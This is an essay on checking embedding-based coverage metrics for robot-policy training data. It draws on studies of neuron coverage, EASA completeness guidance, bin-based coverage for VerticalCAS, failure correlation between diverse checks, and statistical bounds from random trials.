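Software developers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests run, because a line that no test reaches may contain an undiscovered fault. A neural network has no real equivalent of an unreached line, since almost every input passes through almost every unit. Researchers therefore count the units whose output rises above a threshold. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give the original definition. For a test set $T$, a threshold $t$ and a network with units $N$,

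$$NC(T,t)=\frac{\big|\{n\in N:\ f(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}\big|}{|N|},$$

where $f(n,x)$ is the output of unit $n$ for input $x$. If 900 of a network's 1,000 units exceed the threshold for at least one test image, neuron coverage is 90%. Later variants divide each unit's range of outputs into sections, or count only outputs beyond the range that occurred in training.

The threshold affects neuron coverage as strongly as the radius affects embedding coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports the neuron coverage of standard test sets on several networks, including TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centre line.

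| Threshold | LeNet-1 (handwritten digits) | ResNet20 (small photographs) | TinyTaxiNet (runway images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 67.7% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 99.2% | 61.8% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 14.0% | 52.9% |

With the same test images, a developer could report 99% coverage for ResNet20 at a threshold of 0.5, or 14% at a threshold of 0.75. At a threshold of 0, the test set reached full coverage on a network that misclassified 31% of the images. Coverage describes the tests and not the network's answers, so it indicates little about performance.

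Neuron coverage has the same problem as measuring coverage with the policy's own encoder. In the cup-and-plate example, if none of a network's units respond to which side the cup is on, scenes with the cup on the left could be enough to reach 100% neuron coverage, because every unit could be activated without a scene that has the cup on the right.

Neuron coverage treats each unit separately, so it can reach 100% even if no test activates two particular units together. Embedding distance instead compares whole patterns of activity. Evidence against neuron coverage is therefore a reason for caution about embedding coverage but doesn't refute it.

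### Comparisons with robustness and failures

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs. They attacked each classifier with three methods for making adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes calculated to cause errors. They then retrained each classifier separately on the images from each attack, for a total of 100 networks including the originals.

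The study's main robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. Neuron coverage had a rank correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with this score, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. Only one of the eight coverage criteria correlated positively with robustness, and it did so weakly and only on the photographs.

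Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every network, so the correlation compares networks rather than test sets and doesn't show that a test set with higher coverage finds fewer faults. Their retraining results are more relevant to a developer. When they added adversarial images to the data, larger increases in coverage were not associated with larger increases in robustness for any criterion, and the only significant relationship was negative. The pattern also varied by network type, and the correlations for one family were often the opposite of those for the others.

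Yang, Shi and colleagues tested the value of coverage more directly, with nine networks and four datasets. They generated new images, split them by whether they raised coverage, and retrained networks on each group. The two groups of retrained networks did not differ significantly in quality. A search guided by coverage also found fewer failures than one guided by the network's gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each pixel. But retraining on the failures from one search did not fix those from the other, so the coverage-guided search had found some problems that the gradient-guided search missed.

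*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies in which coverage rose with the number of misclassified images when the test sets contained adversarial inputs, but had no significant correlation with it when they contained only natural images. Most proposals for coverage criteria had relied on adversarial inputs for their evidence.

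An embedding metric could mislead its developers in the same way if they validated it only on conspicuous disturbances, such as blue light. The validation needs to include natural gaps of the kind the assessor is worried about.

All of these comparisons use old networks that classify small images, so they are a precedent for testing robot policies but not direct evidence about those policies.

### Diversity measured with a separate network

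Aghababaeyan and colleagues proposed an alternative that resembles an outside-encoder metric. They passed test images through VGG-16, a separate image classifier that had already learned from a large photograph collection, and measured how widely the resulting features were spread. If $V_S$ is a matrix with one row of features for each image in the test set $S$, their geometric diversity is

$$G(S)=\det\big(V_SV_S^\top\big).$$

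This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images whose feature vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, it equals $1-c^2$. A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75, while the 0.99 from the cup-and-plate example gives 0.02. The mirrored scene would therefore get almost no credit for improving the test set, although it is the scene the developer needs.

The team then needed a way to count faults. A network may misclassify many images for one underlying reason, and a developer learns little more from a test set that exposes the same weakness 50 times than from one that exposes it once. The team clustered the misclassified images by VGG-16 features, true class and predicted class. They counted each cluster as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network.

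To check whether the clusters were meaningful, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images from one of the ten largest clusters at a time. The networks then correctly classified 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that cluster, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to capture common causes, though imperfectly.

The main experiment used 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. In four pairings of network and dataset, the rank correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. The correlation for neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.29 and was statistically significant in two of 20 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. Diversity clearly correlated better with faults, but even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in ranks.

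The result is also partly circular, because both the diversity score and most of the information that defined a fault came from VGG-16. If VGG-16 gives nearly the same features to two different kinds of mistake, the diversity score will increase little when both are included, and the clustering may count them as one fault. The evaluation would then miss the score's failure to distinguish them.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues examined a related worry, that any widely spread sample would touch more clusters whether or not the clusters represented faults. They clustered all the test images, including the correctly classified ones, and found that touching more of these clusters did not correlate with finding more faults. That is reassuring, but the check also uses VGG-16, so it can't reveal distinct faults that VGG-16 merges.

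In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor neuron coverage correlated significantly with the plain misclassification rate. The team considers that rate misleading because it counts repeated failures, which is a fair argument when choosing what to test on a small budget. However, an assessor who wants to know how often a robot will fail needs the rate, which also has the advantage of not depending on VGG-16. Repeating the experiment with a different network, or a person, to sort the mistakes into faults could settle much of this.

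### What EASA asks for

EASA's guidance on learning assurance adapts the development process for aircraft software to components that learn from data. Its objective DM-08 concerns data management. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the accompanying text, which calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. The paper cites DM-08 and a second objective, LM-16, for details of how developers should define the ODD and verify a system across it. According to the paper, EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into boxes but doesn't specify how to demonstrate the necessary level of completeness.

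A test set can be representative without being complete. Suppose a robot works in daylight 99% of the time and by lamplight 1% of the time. A thousand test scenes, ten of them by lamplight, would be representative of the lighting. The set would still be incomplete if all ten lamplit scenes showed the same table and the ODD included other tables.

Embedding coverage, as the share of expected inputs near the data, is not enough to show that the data meet the completeness requirement. Coverage can be 99% when the data contain no lamplit scenes, even if the encoder separates such scenes perfectly from daylight ones. To support a claim of completeness, a developer would have to report coverage separately for each part of the ODD.

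EASA is still revising this guidance. DM-08 and LM-16 come from Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, dated March 2024. According to a summary EASA (2026) prepared for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the agency published its first proposed AI specifications on 10 November 2025 and a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which a human may not be present. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

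*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the proposed specifications had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A further proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. Anyone who cites DM-08 should therefore name the issue they used and check the wording again when EASA finalises the next issue.

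These documents apply to aviation, so they place no duty on the maker of a kitchen or warehouse robot. A robot developer would have to check separately whether robot-safety standards or EU machinery law require comparable evidence about data. The nearest legal link is the EU's AI Act, which applies across industries and whose Chapter III, Section 2 EASA presents its proposed specifications as a response to. The developer can borrow aviation's definitions of completeness and representativeness, but meeting them would not by itself show compliance with the law on robots.

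### The MLEAP review of assessment methods

EASA also commissioned research on how developers might meet its objectives. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of a two-year project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. It represents their opinion, not EASA's. The project partly concerned how to assess completeness and representativeness. The team drew on more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that influence these properties, such as the requirements that shape the ODD and the way a system is developed.

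The consortium tried academic methods and commercial tools on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The methods produced results for tables of numbers and for images. The consortium also tried to assess speech data through embeddings, and reports that this "did not yield helpful results". This one failure on speech is a reason to ask for evidence in each new setting, though it doesn't show that image embeddings would fail.

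The consortium dismissed few methods for poor performance, and it calls the overall results encouraging. Its main complaint is that most of the methods were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness. None could isolate the effect of even some of the influencing factors, so experts had to interpret all the results carefully.

The consortium concludes that an assessment should rest on both the ODD and the trained model. The ODD determines what data the developer should collect before training, and the model's behaviour then helps the developer find biases and adjust the dataset. An own-encoder metric belongs to the model-based part of the assessment. It can help the developer refine the dataset, but it can't replace requirements written independently of the model.

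### Coverage of explicit bins

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, turn the completeness requirement into a calculation. They divide the range of each parameter into bins and form every combination of bins. They then remove combinations that can't occur or that pose no danger. If $B$ is the set of combinations that remain and $B_{\text{cov}}$ is the set of those that contain at least one test, they require

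$$\frac{|B_{\text{cov}}|}{|B|}=1.$$

Any lower figure comes with a list of the missing combinations. A developer can translate each entry into physical values, run the corresponding test and repeat the calculation.

Several decisions come before the count. The developer may group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain, after checking that the grouping doesn't hide a dangerous difference. The developer can then exclude combinations that are physically impossible, but can exclude those that are only statistically very unlikely only if the certification authority accepts that weaker standard. Parameters that strongly affect safety should have narrower bins.

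Their case study is VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

| Variable | Range | Initial bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
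| Previous advice | Nine values | 9 | 1 |

The initial bins give 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to a single bin each, which left 192,000. They then applied two rules. The first excludes aircraft that are too far apart in altitude to come within 100 feet of each other in the time $\tau$ that remains. With the other aircraft in level flight, the largest altitude difference that still matters, in feet, is

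$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\Big(1500,\ 100+\tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\Big),$$

with $\tau$ in seconds. Six seconds before closest approach, for example, the limit is 420 feet. Beyond about 26 seconds, the whole range counts. The other rule excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

Together, the rules cut the space by 60.2%, to 76,416 combinations. The team's existing simulations contained 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows that a large dataset can be concentrated in a small part of the ODD. Embedding coverage is also meant to detect this problem.

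Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but this seems too strong. Suppose an aircraft is 50 feet below another and descending at 400 feet per minute, three seconds before closest approach. It will be 70 feet below when they pass, which is within the 100-foot threshold for a near collision. The rule excludes this encounter as harmless because the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This rule alone removes half of the 192,000 combinations. Keeping the encounters that stay within 100 feet would fix the problem with little drawback.

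The much larger reduction before the 60% also deserves scrutiny. VerticalCAS takes its previous advice into account to avoid repeatedly reversing itself, so the right advice can differ between two encounters with identical geometry. With one bin for all nine values of the previous advice, a single test counts as covering them all. A bin can therefore ignore differences that matter, just as an encoder can. But the developer has written this bin down, so a reviewer can see it and ask for nine bins instead. An encoder's weights contain no comparable statement of which differences it ignores.

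As Stefani and colleagues acknowledge, full coverage would also show only that every combination had been tested at least once, not that the system behaved correctly in those tests. They add that covering the input parameters doesn't guarantee coverage of a network's internal features, which may not distinguish inputs with different meanings.

### Why images and instructions resist a list

A robot developer could use the same method for measurable conditions such as table height, light level and the position of a cup. In the cup-and-plate example, two bins for which side the cup is on would have exposed the gap that the encoder missed. A grid of positions would also help with the hypothetical candle that makes a policy fail in only a few places, because one run at each position would be certain to include those places.

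The difficulty is that someone has to think to list the candle. VerticalCAS's designers built it to use five variables, but a camera image can vary in ways that no one has listed, such as a reflection on a spoon or a sleeve across the lens. Flight data also include a measured altitude, whereas a person or another model has to assign a photograph a number for clutter, and a model may have blind spots of its own.

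Ten factors with ten bins each give 10 billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at one per second. Stefani and colleagues could shorten their list of combinations with the equations of vertical motion, but no equation shows which arrangements of objects on a kitchen table are harmless, so a developer would have to rely on judgement to decide which combinations to remove.

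Instructions are even harder to cover. The German method requires parameters that have a natural order or that a developer can convert to an ordered scale, as when times of day become light levels. Verbs and object names have no such order, and Stefani and colleagues leave purely categorical parameters outside the method's scope. A simple template with 20 verbs, 50 objects, 10 spatial relations and 50 destinations allows 500,000 instructions, not counting rewordings. Rewordings matter too, because in the tests of π0.5, replacing "plate" with "dish" could change the result.

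Embeddings are attractive because an encoder gives any photograph or sentence a position in the same space as the data, without a list of factors or a label for each one. It can also place "dish" near "plate", although neither word has a numerical value.

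## Independent checks on embedding-based coverage

A developer who can't list every way a kitchen may vary has good reason to measure coverage with embeddings, but still has to find out which gaps the metric misses. To check the metric, the developer can compare it with physical measurements, remove known conditions from the data and see whether measured coverage falls, compare the results with those from a second encoder, settle on the metric before collecting data, and run the robot in randomly chosen scenes that are rated as covered. These checks can miss gaps too, so a check is most useful when the gaps it misses differ from those the metric misses.

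### What makes two checks independent

Two checks are independent if learning that one missed a gap doesn't change the probability that the other missed it too. An assessor can rarely measure this directly, because the gaps that matter most are the unknown ones. Instead, the assessor can look at whether the checks share training data, an architecture, a training objective, or the assumptions of the people who set them up.

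Training data seems to strongly affect whether two models fail on the same inputs. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) counts how often exactly one of two image classifiers gets a picture right. This happened least often when the classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, and more often as their training methods diverged, up to training on different datasets.

Repeating the coverage measurement with an embedding model of a different architecture is a weaker check, because different architectures can pick up the same bias from their training data. Stojnić and colleagues repeated their image-compression experiment with two vision transformers in place of a convolutional network. All three networks became more sensitive to compression settings when those settings correlated with the subjects of the training pictures.

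CLIP and DINO have different training objectives, but *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) points out that CLIP and SigLIP were also trained on datasets up to 100 times larger than DINO's. Comparing the public models therefore can't show which difference explains their behaviour. A developer who picks DINO because it was trained without captions may be relying partly on a difference in data that a later version could remove.

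Shared human assumptions are the easiest to overlook. Suppose the same team chooses the scenes to demonstrate, the photographs that represent expected use and the factors to measure. If nobody on the team thinks of a cup to the right of the plate, changing the encoder won't reveal the gap.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that teams writing the same program separately would make independent errors, so that if a vote decided the output, an error by one team should do no harm. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it. Every program passed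 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, the number would have been about 126, a figure implied by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report.

Keeping the teams apart didn't prevent shared failures. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on every one of them. Less than one shared failure would be expected by chance. Some of the shared mistakes came from the same gap in knowledge. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited.

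Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a reason to think the experiment was close to a worst case. The interceptor program combines many conditions with OR, so an error in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. That happens on the same inputs for every program, so even unrelated errors tend to make the programs fail together.

AI-written programs behave similarly. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on less than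 one input in a million. Several imperfect checks on coverage can likewise be worth having, even though an assessor can't multiply their error rates together to get a combined rate.

### The chance that two checks miss the same gap

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that checks A and B miss a randomly chosen gap, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The definition of correlation gives

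$$P(\text{both miss})=p_A\,p_B+\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

If checks A and B each miss 10% of gaps, the "probability that both miss a gap" is $0.01+0.09\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Independent checks would both miss 1% of gaps, but at a correlation of 0.5 they would both miss 5.5%. Of every 100 gaps that A misses, B would then catch 45 instead of 90. Failures can be this correlated even in programs written by people who never met. The correlation was 0.59 for the Virginia and Irvine programs that shared 323 failures, though this was the highest for any pair across the two universities, and most were far lower.

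The checks' misses can correlate even if neither check copied anything from the other. Bishop describes a theoretical result that failures are dependent whenever some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 800 of 1,000 gaps are easy, such as a missing lighting condition, and both checks always find them. The other 200 are hard, such as two small objects that have swapped places, and each check misses half of them at random. Each check then misses 10% of all gaps, but both miss the same 50, or 5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. Adding a third check of the same kind would still leave 25 gaps unfound, while three independent checks that each miss 10% would leave one.

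The correlation can also be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that a system built from such versions would be more reliable than if they failed independently. This favours pairing methods with opposite weaknesses rather than the two that score best individually. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, similarly shows that the value of a combination depends on how good each technique is and on the dependence between them.

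Adding a human reviewer doesn't reduce the correlation to zero. *LAION-C* (2025) compares people and vision models on unusual images using error consistency, which measures how much more often two observers are right or wrong together than chance predicts. Error consistency equals $\rho$ when both observers have the same error rate. The values ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, so people and models often made different mistakes but still shared more mistakes than chance predicts.

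### Physical measurements

A developer can check embedding coverage against properties of each scene that are measured without the encoder. Motion capture or printed markers can give each object's position, a light meter can give the brightness, and calibration can give the camera's position. A simulator already has these values. The developer divides each property into bins, counts the demonstrations in each bin, and calculates embedding coverage separately for the expected scenes in each bin.

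In the cup-and-plate example, coverage is 100% both in the bin for cups on the left, which has 1,000 demonstrations, and in the bin for cups on the right, which has none. The empty bin's score shows that the metric is wrong. If a bin has many demonstrations but low coverage, this suggests that the encoder is sensitive to a harmless difference, such as a new camera. The bin may also be too broad, with demonstrations that are all alike.

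The check mainly requires equipment and time to measure each scene. If an existing dataset lacks these measurements, people could annotate a random sample of a few hundred scenes. The check can't reveal a factor that nobody thought to measure.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage of explicit bins and coverage of a network's internal features complementary, but they do not compare the two. DataEval's *Identify gaps in a labeled dataset* puts two such views side by side, using class labels assigned by people and embeddings from a small image classifier. In robotics, Liu and Ding similarly compared embedding distances with an object's true distance from its goal, although their comparison concerned outcomes within single simulated scenes rather than coverage.

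### Seeded gaps

A developer can also test the metric on a known gap by removing every demonstration of one condition, such as lamplight, from the data and checking whether the metric reports lamplit scenes as uncovered. The developer then retrains the policy on the reduced data and compares its performance in lamplight with that of the policy trained on all the data. If the metric reports no gap but only the retrained policy fails, the metric has missed a gap that matters. If the metric reports a gap but the retrained policy succeeds, that is a false alarm, perhaps because the policy had learned about lamplight in earlier training.

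If the coverage metric uses the policy's own encoder, the developer should measure coverage with the retrained policy's encoder. The original policy's encoder may separate lamplight from daylight only because that policy learned from the lamplit demonstrations. Even with the retrained encoder, the test doesn't perfectly imitate a real gap if the web images used in pretraining included many lamplit rooms.

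Suppose the metric reports 27 of 30 seeded gaps. With $\hat p=0.9$, $n=30$ and $z=1.96$, the Wilson formula gives the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}=\frac{0.964\pm0.125}{1.128},$$

or 74% to 97%. A metric that found 90% of the gaps in the test might therefore miss a quarter of gaps like them. To show with 95% confidence that the metric finds at least 90%, it would have to find 29 out of 29, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

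The interval is also valid only if the seeded gaps resemble the gaps the developer is worried about. Suppose 20 of the 30 seeded gaps concern lighting and ten concern the arrangement of objects. If the metric finds all 20 lighting gaps, it has found only seven of the arrangement gaps, and the interval for those alone is 40% to 89%. The developer should report results for each kind of gap separately and seed as many arrangement gaps as possible, since embeddings often capture arrangement poorly.

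A metric that always reports a gap would score 30 out of 30, so the test needs controls. In a control, the developer removes the same number of demonstrations at random but keeps some from every condition. The metric should then report no new gap.

This check requires 1,200 robot runs if both policies get 20 trials on each of 30 gaps. At two minutes a run, that takes 40 hours, and there may be 30 policies to train. Removing several unrelated conditions at once reduces the number of policies to train. Even so, 20 trials can detect only a large drop in success. The check also can't include a condition that was never in the data, so its results extend to unknown gaps only if those resemble the known ones.

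DataEval's tutorial does the metric's half of this test on photographs from CIFAR-10. It plants six gaps: two missing classes, a class with only 30 images, and three classes that seem to have plenty of images but are partly or wholly copies or blends of a few pictures. Embeddings revealed the three classes with copies and blends. The class with 30 images looked normally varied, and only the count revealed the problem. Finding the missing classes required a written list of the classes that should exist. The planted faults were extreme, including 300 nearly identical images of one ship. The tutorial also doesn't retrain a classifier to see which gaps do harm. Asudeh and colleagues did train classifiers after deleting part of their cat picture, but they measured coverage by position rather than with embeddings.

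### A second encoder

Comparing two encoders takes the least work of these checks. The developer uses each encoder to calculate the distance from every expected scene to the data. Each encoder needs its own coverage radius because a cosine distance of 0.05 may be large for one and small for the other. The developer sets the two radii so that the same share of ordinary held-out scenes, say 95%, counts as covered. Someone who knows the correct actions then reviews the expected scenes that are covered under one encoder but not the other. If there are 300 such scenes out of 10,000, reviewing them at one minute each would take five hours.

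The second encoder should differ from both the first and the policy's own. For a π0 policy, this rules out SigLIP and makes CLIP a poor choice. DINO is a better candidate, at least for fine detail.

The search for CLIP-blind pairs already used disagreement between encoders to find blind spots. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) applies a similar idea to individual predictions. It leaves CLIP or SigLIP unchanged and uses a second encoder, such as DINO, to measure how closely an image resembles typical members of each class. This helps identify CLIP's confident but wrong predictions. Both methods concern recognition, so a coverage check would also need someone to judge whether two inputs require different actions.

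Agreement between the encoders is much weaker evidence than disagreement. All 17 encoders that Cao and colleagues tested scored below chance at finding the altered view of a room, even though they came from three families with different training methods. The reviewer should therefore also look at a random sample of scenes that count as covered under both encoders.

Seeded gaps can show how much the two encoders' errors overlap. Suppose each encoder misses three of 30 gaps, and two of the missed gaps are the same. If their misses were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be about 0.3. The estimated correlation between their misses is $(2/30-0.01)/0.09\approx0.63$. Thirty gaps are too few for a precise estimate, but a result like this would be a reason to replace the second encoder.

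### Labels from a vision-language model

Physical measurements are slow to collect, so one alternative is to have a vision-language model describe each scene. In *Test-Time Coverage*, Chang, Shen and colleagues describe TTCov, a system of this kind that they developed at NVIDIA for self-driving cars. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes captions for driving videos, and TTCov breaks the captions into short propositions such as "pedestrian crosses crosswalk". It removes details such as colour, size and number, groups similar phrases with a sentence encoder, and then uses a language model to check whether each group shares one meaning.

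The developer supplies unlabelled videos from the places where the car will drive. For each proposition $L$, TTCov calculates a target frequency:

$$p^\star(L)=\frac{\text{number of target videos that contain }L}{\sum_{L'}\text{number of target videos that contain }L'}.$$

It then adds training videos one at a time, choosing whichever brings the frequencies in the training set closest to the target. A person can read the resulting list and notice that it has no entry for a school bus, for example, but can't read an embedding this way. Propositions can also record actions and relations that a pooled image vector may lose.

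But the labels are only partly independent of an embedding metric. The labelling model has its own image encoder, which may be related to the policy's and was probably trained on many of the same web images and captions. If that encoder doesn't distinguish which side of the plate a cup is on, the model's captions will omit the fact or get it wrong. TTCov also matches propositions with a sentence encoder, which could again merge "place" with "drop". The language model's check should catch some of these errors, unless it makes the same mistake.

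The system also deliberately removes some differences. Chang and colleagues reason that a car should avoid pedestrians whatever their number or the colour of their shirts. That makes sense for driving, but a robot asked for the large red cup needs both the size and the colour. A developer who adapted the method would have to decide which details to keep, and the labels would miss any relevant detail the developer left out. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that TTCov can't represent a rare event absent from both the target videos and the language model's knowledge.

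Checking only a labeller's answers can overstate how good it is. Cao and colleagues asked six vision-language models to explain how they had identified the altered view of a room. Of 1,368 correct choices, 404 (30%) lacked valid supporting evidence. Anyone who checks a sample of labels should therefore also check the stated reasons.

Measurements can make the labels more reliable, because a labeller that receives measured positions depends less on its own vision. On 20 questions about objects that had moved, GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 4 correctly when told how to compare the views and 14 when it also received the exact camera positions. Measured positions would also reduce the dependence on model vision in the second stage of RADAR, which uses a Gemini model to compare demonstrations.

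### Fixing the metric in advance

A developer who calculates coverage after collecting the data can try several encoders and radii and report the most flattering result. Five encoders and four radii give 20 combinations. If each had a 10% chance of passing an inadequate dataset, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passed would be $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Correlation between the results would lower this figure, but it would still be well above 10%.

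The remedy is for the developer to write down the encoder, its exact weights, the layer, the pooling method, the radius, the pass mark and the method for sampling expected scenes, and to file the document with the assessor before collecting any data. This takes almost no effort. If the metric uses the policy's own encoder, the developer can specify only the procedure in advance, because the final policy doesn't exist yet.

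Even well-meant changes can weaken the evidence, as when Majumdar and colleagues recalculated RoboART's threshold after seeing it fail. If a change is unavoidable, the developer should record it and repeat the assessment on new scenes. Cao and colleagues followed a similar rule when they froze all 1,000 benchmark questions before testing any people or models on them.

Even if the metric is fixed in advance, a developer can choose data to satisfy it. TTCov, for example, selected videos to reduce their divergence from the target frequencies, and was then judged on that same divergence. Unsurprisingly, it scored 0.15, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.34 for two other selection methods.

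Chang and colleagues also trained a driving system on each selection, which gives a more independent test. With equal amounts of data, TTCov's selection scored 24.4 on a driving benchmark, compared with 23.6 and 23.5 for the other two methods and 24.7 for a set curated by people. TTCov's advantage over the other two methods was much smaller than one would expect from the divergence. When they favoured rare propositions, the divergence rose to 0.21 and the driving score to 26.2. Large mismatches went with worse driving, but beyond a certain point, matching the target more closely didn't improve driving.

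A developer can still use embeddings to decide what data to collect. The assessment should then use a different encoder and a sample of expected scenes that the collection team hasn't seen. Otherwise a high score may show only that the team optimised for the score.

### Random trials inside covered regions

Unlike these checks, trials of the policy can directly show how often the robot fails in scenes that the metric classifies as covered. The developer draws scenes at random from the expected conditions, keeps those within the radius, sets them up and runs the policy. A random number generator should choose the scenes, since a tester may unintentionally avoid awkward arrangements.

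If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Robot time at two minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 2 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

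One failure in 299 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Many current policies would fail far more often than that. For these policies, the useful comparison is between failure rates inside and outside the covered region. If the two rates are about the same, the coverage metric provides little information about safety.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that a result from one environment doesn't carry over to another. A simulator makes thousands of trials practical, but its results are weak evidence about the real robot until someone has compared the two. The limit also applies only to the average failure rate over all covered scenes. A policy that always fails in a particular 0.2% of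 them, and nowhere else, would have a 55% chance of passing all 299 trials.

Testing the riskiest scenes first finds failures faster but doesn't measure their overall rate. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, ranked images by how badly 44 classifiers performed on artificially degraded versions of them, then tested the rankings on existing datasets of the same images photographed from a screen or a print. The riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% of those on prints, compared with about 20% expected from a random fifth. But the remaining images still contained a third of the screen failures and more than half of the print failures. A developer with a limited budget could use the ranking to find faults to repair, then take a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

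For the most demanding applications, no feasible number of trials is enough. Littlewood and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for aircraft control systems. By the same formula, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing can't establish reliability at that level. Littlewood and colleagues also report that the UK's nuclear inspectorate accepted one failure per 1,000 demands for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor, a level that about 3,000 trials could support. Many household tasks need no more reliability than that, but a robot that handles knives or hot liquids near people may need more.

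Random trials across all expected scenes would give an upper limit on the failure rate without an embedding. The embedding adds most if the robot can calculate the same distance while working and stop when a scene falls outside the radius. The failure-rate limit for covered scenes, $p_{\max}$, then applies to every scene in which the robot acts. If the robot doesn't stop, a cautious assessor would assume that it fails in every uncovered scene. With coverage $C$, the overall failure rate is then at most $(1-C)+C\,p_{\max}$. At 96% coverage and a 1% limit for covered scenes, that is about 5%, including four percentage points from uncovered scenes.

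### An assurance argument

An assurance argument consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the findings that would defeat it. For a hypothetical kitchen robot, the claim might be that within the stated operational design domain (ODD), the robot fails in fewer than 1% of the scenes in which it acts, because it stops whenever a scene lies outside the coverage radius. The ODD would list the kinds of kitchen, object, lighting and instruction.

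| Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The developer fixed the metric before collecting data and chose the data by other means | The developer changed the encoder or radius after seeing results, or used the metric to select the data |
| Coverage agrees with measured object positions, light levels and camera positions | The metric reports a bin as covered although it contains no demonstrations |
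| The metric reported all 29 seeded gaps and raised few alarms on the controls | The metric misses a further seeded gap, and the retrained policy fails there |
| Reviewers found no missed gaps among the disagreements with a second encoder or the sample on which both agreed | Two scenes within the radius of each other need clearly different actions, and the data contain only one of them |
| The robot completed 299 random trials in covered scenes without a failure | A further random sample puts the upper limit above 1%, or the trial scenes prove unlike those in use |

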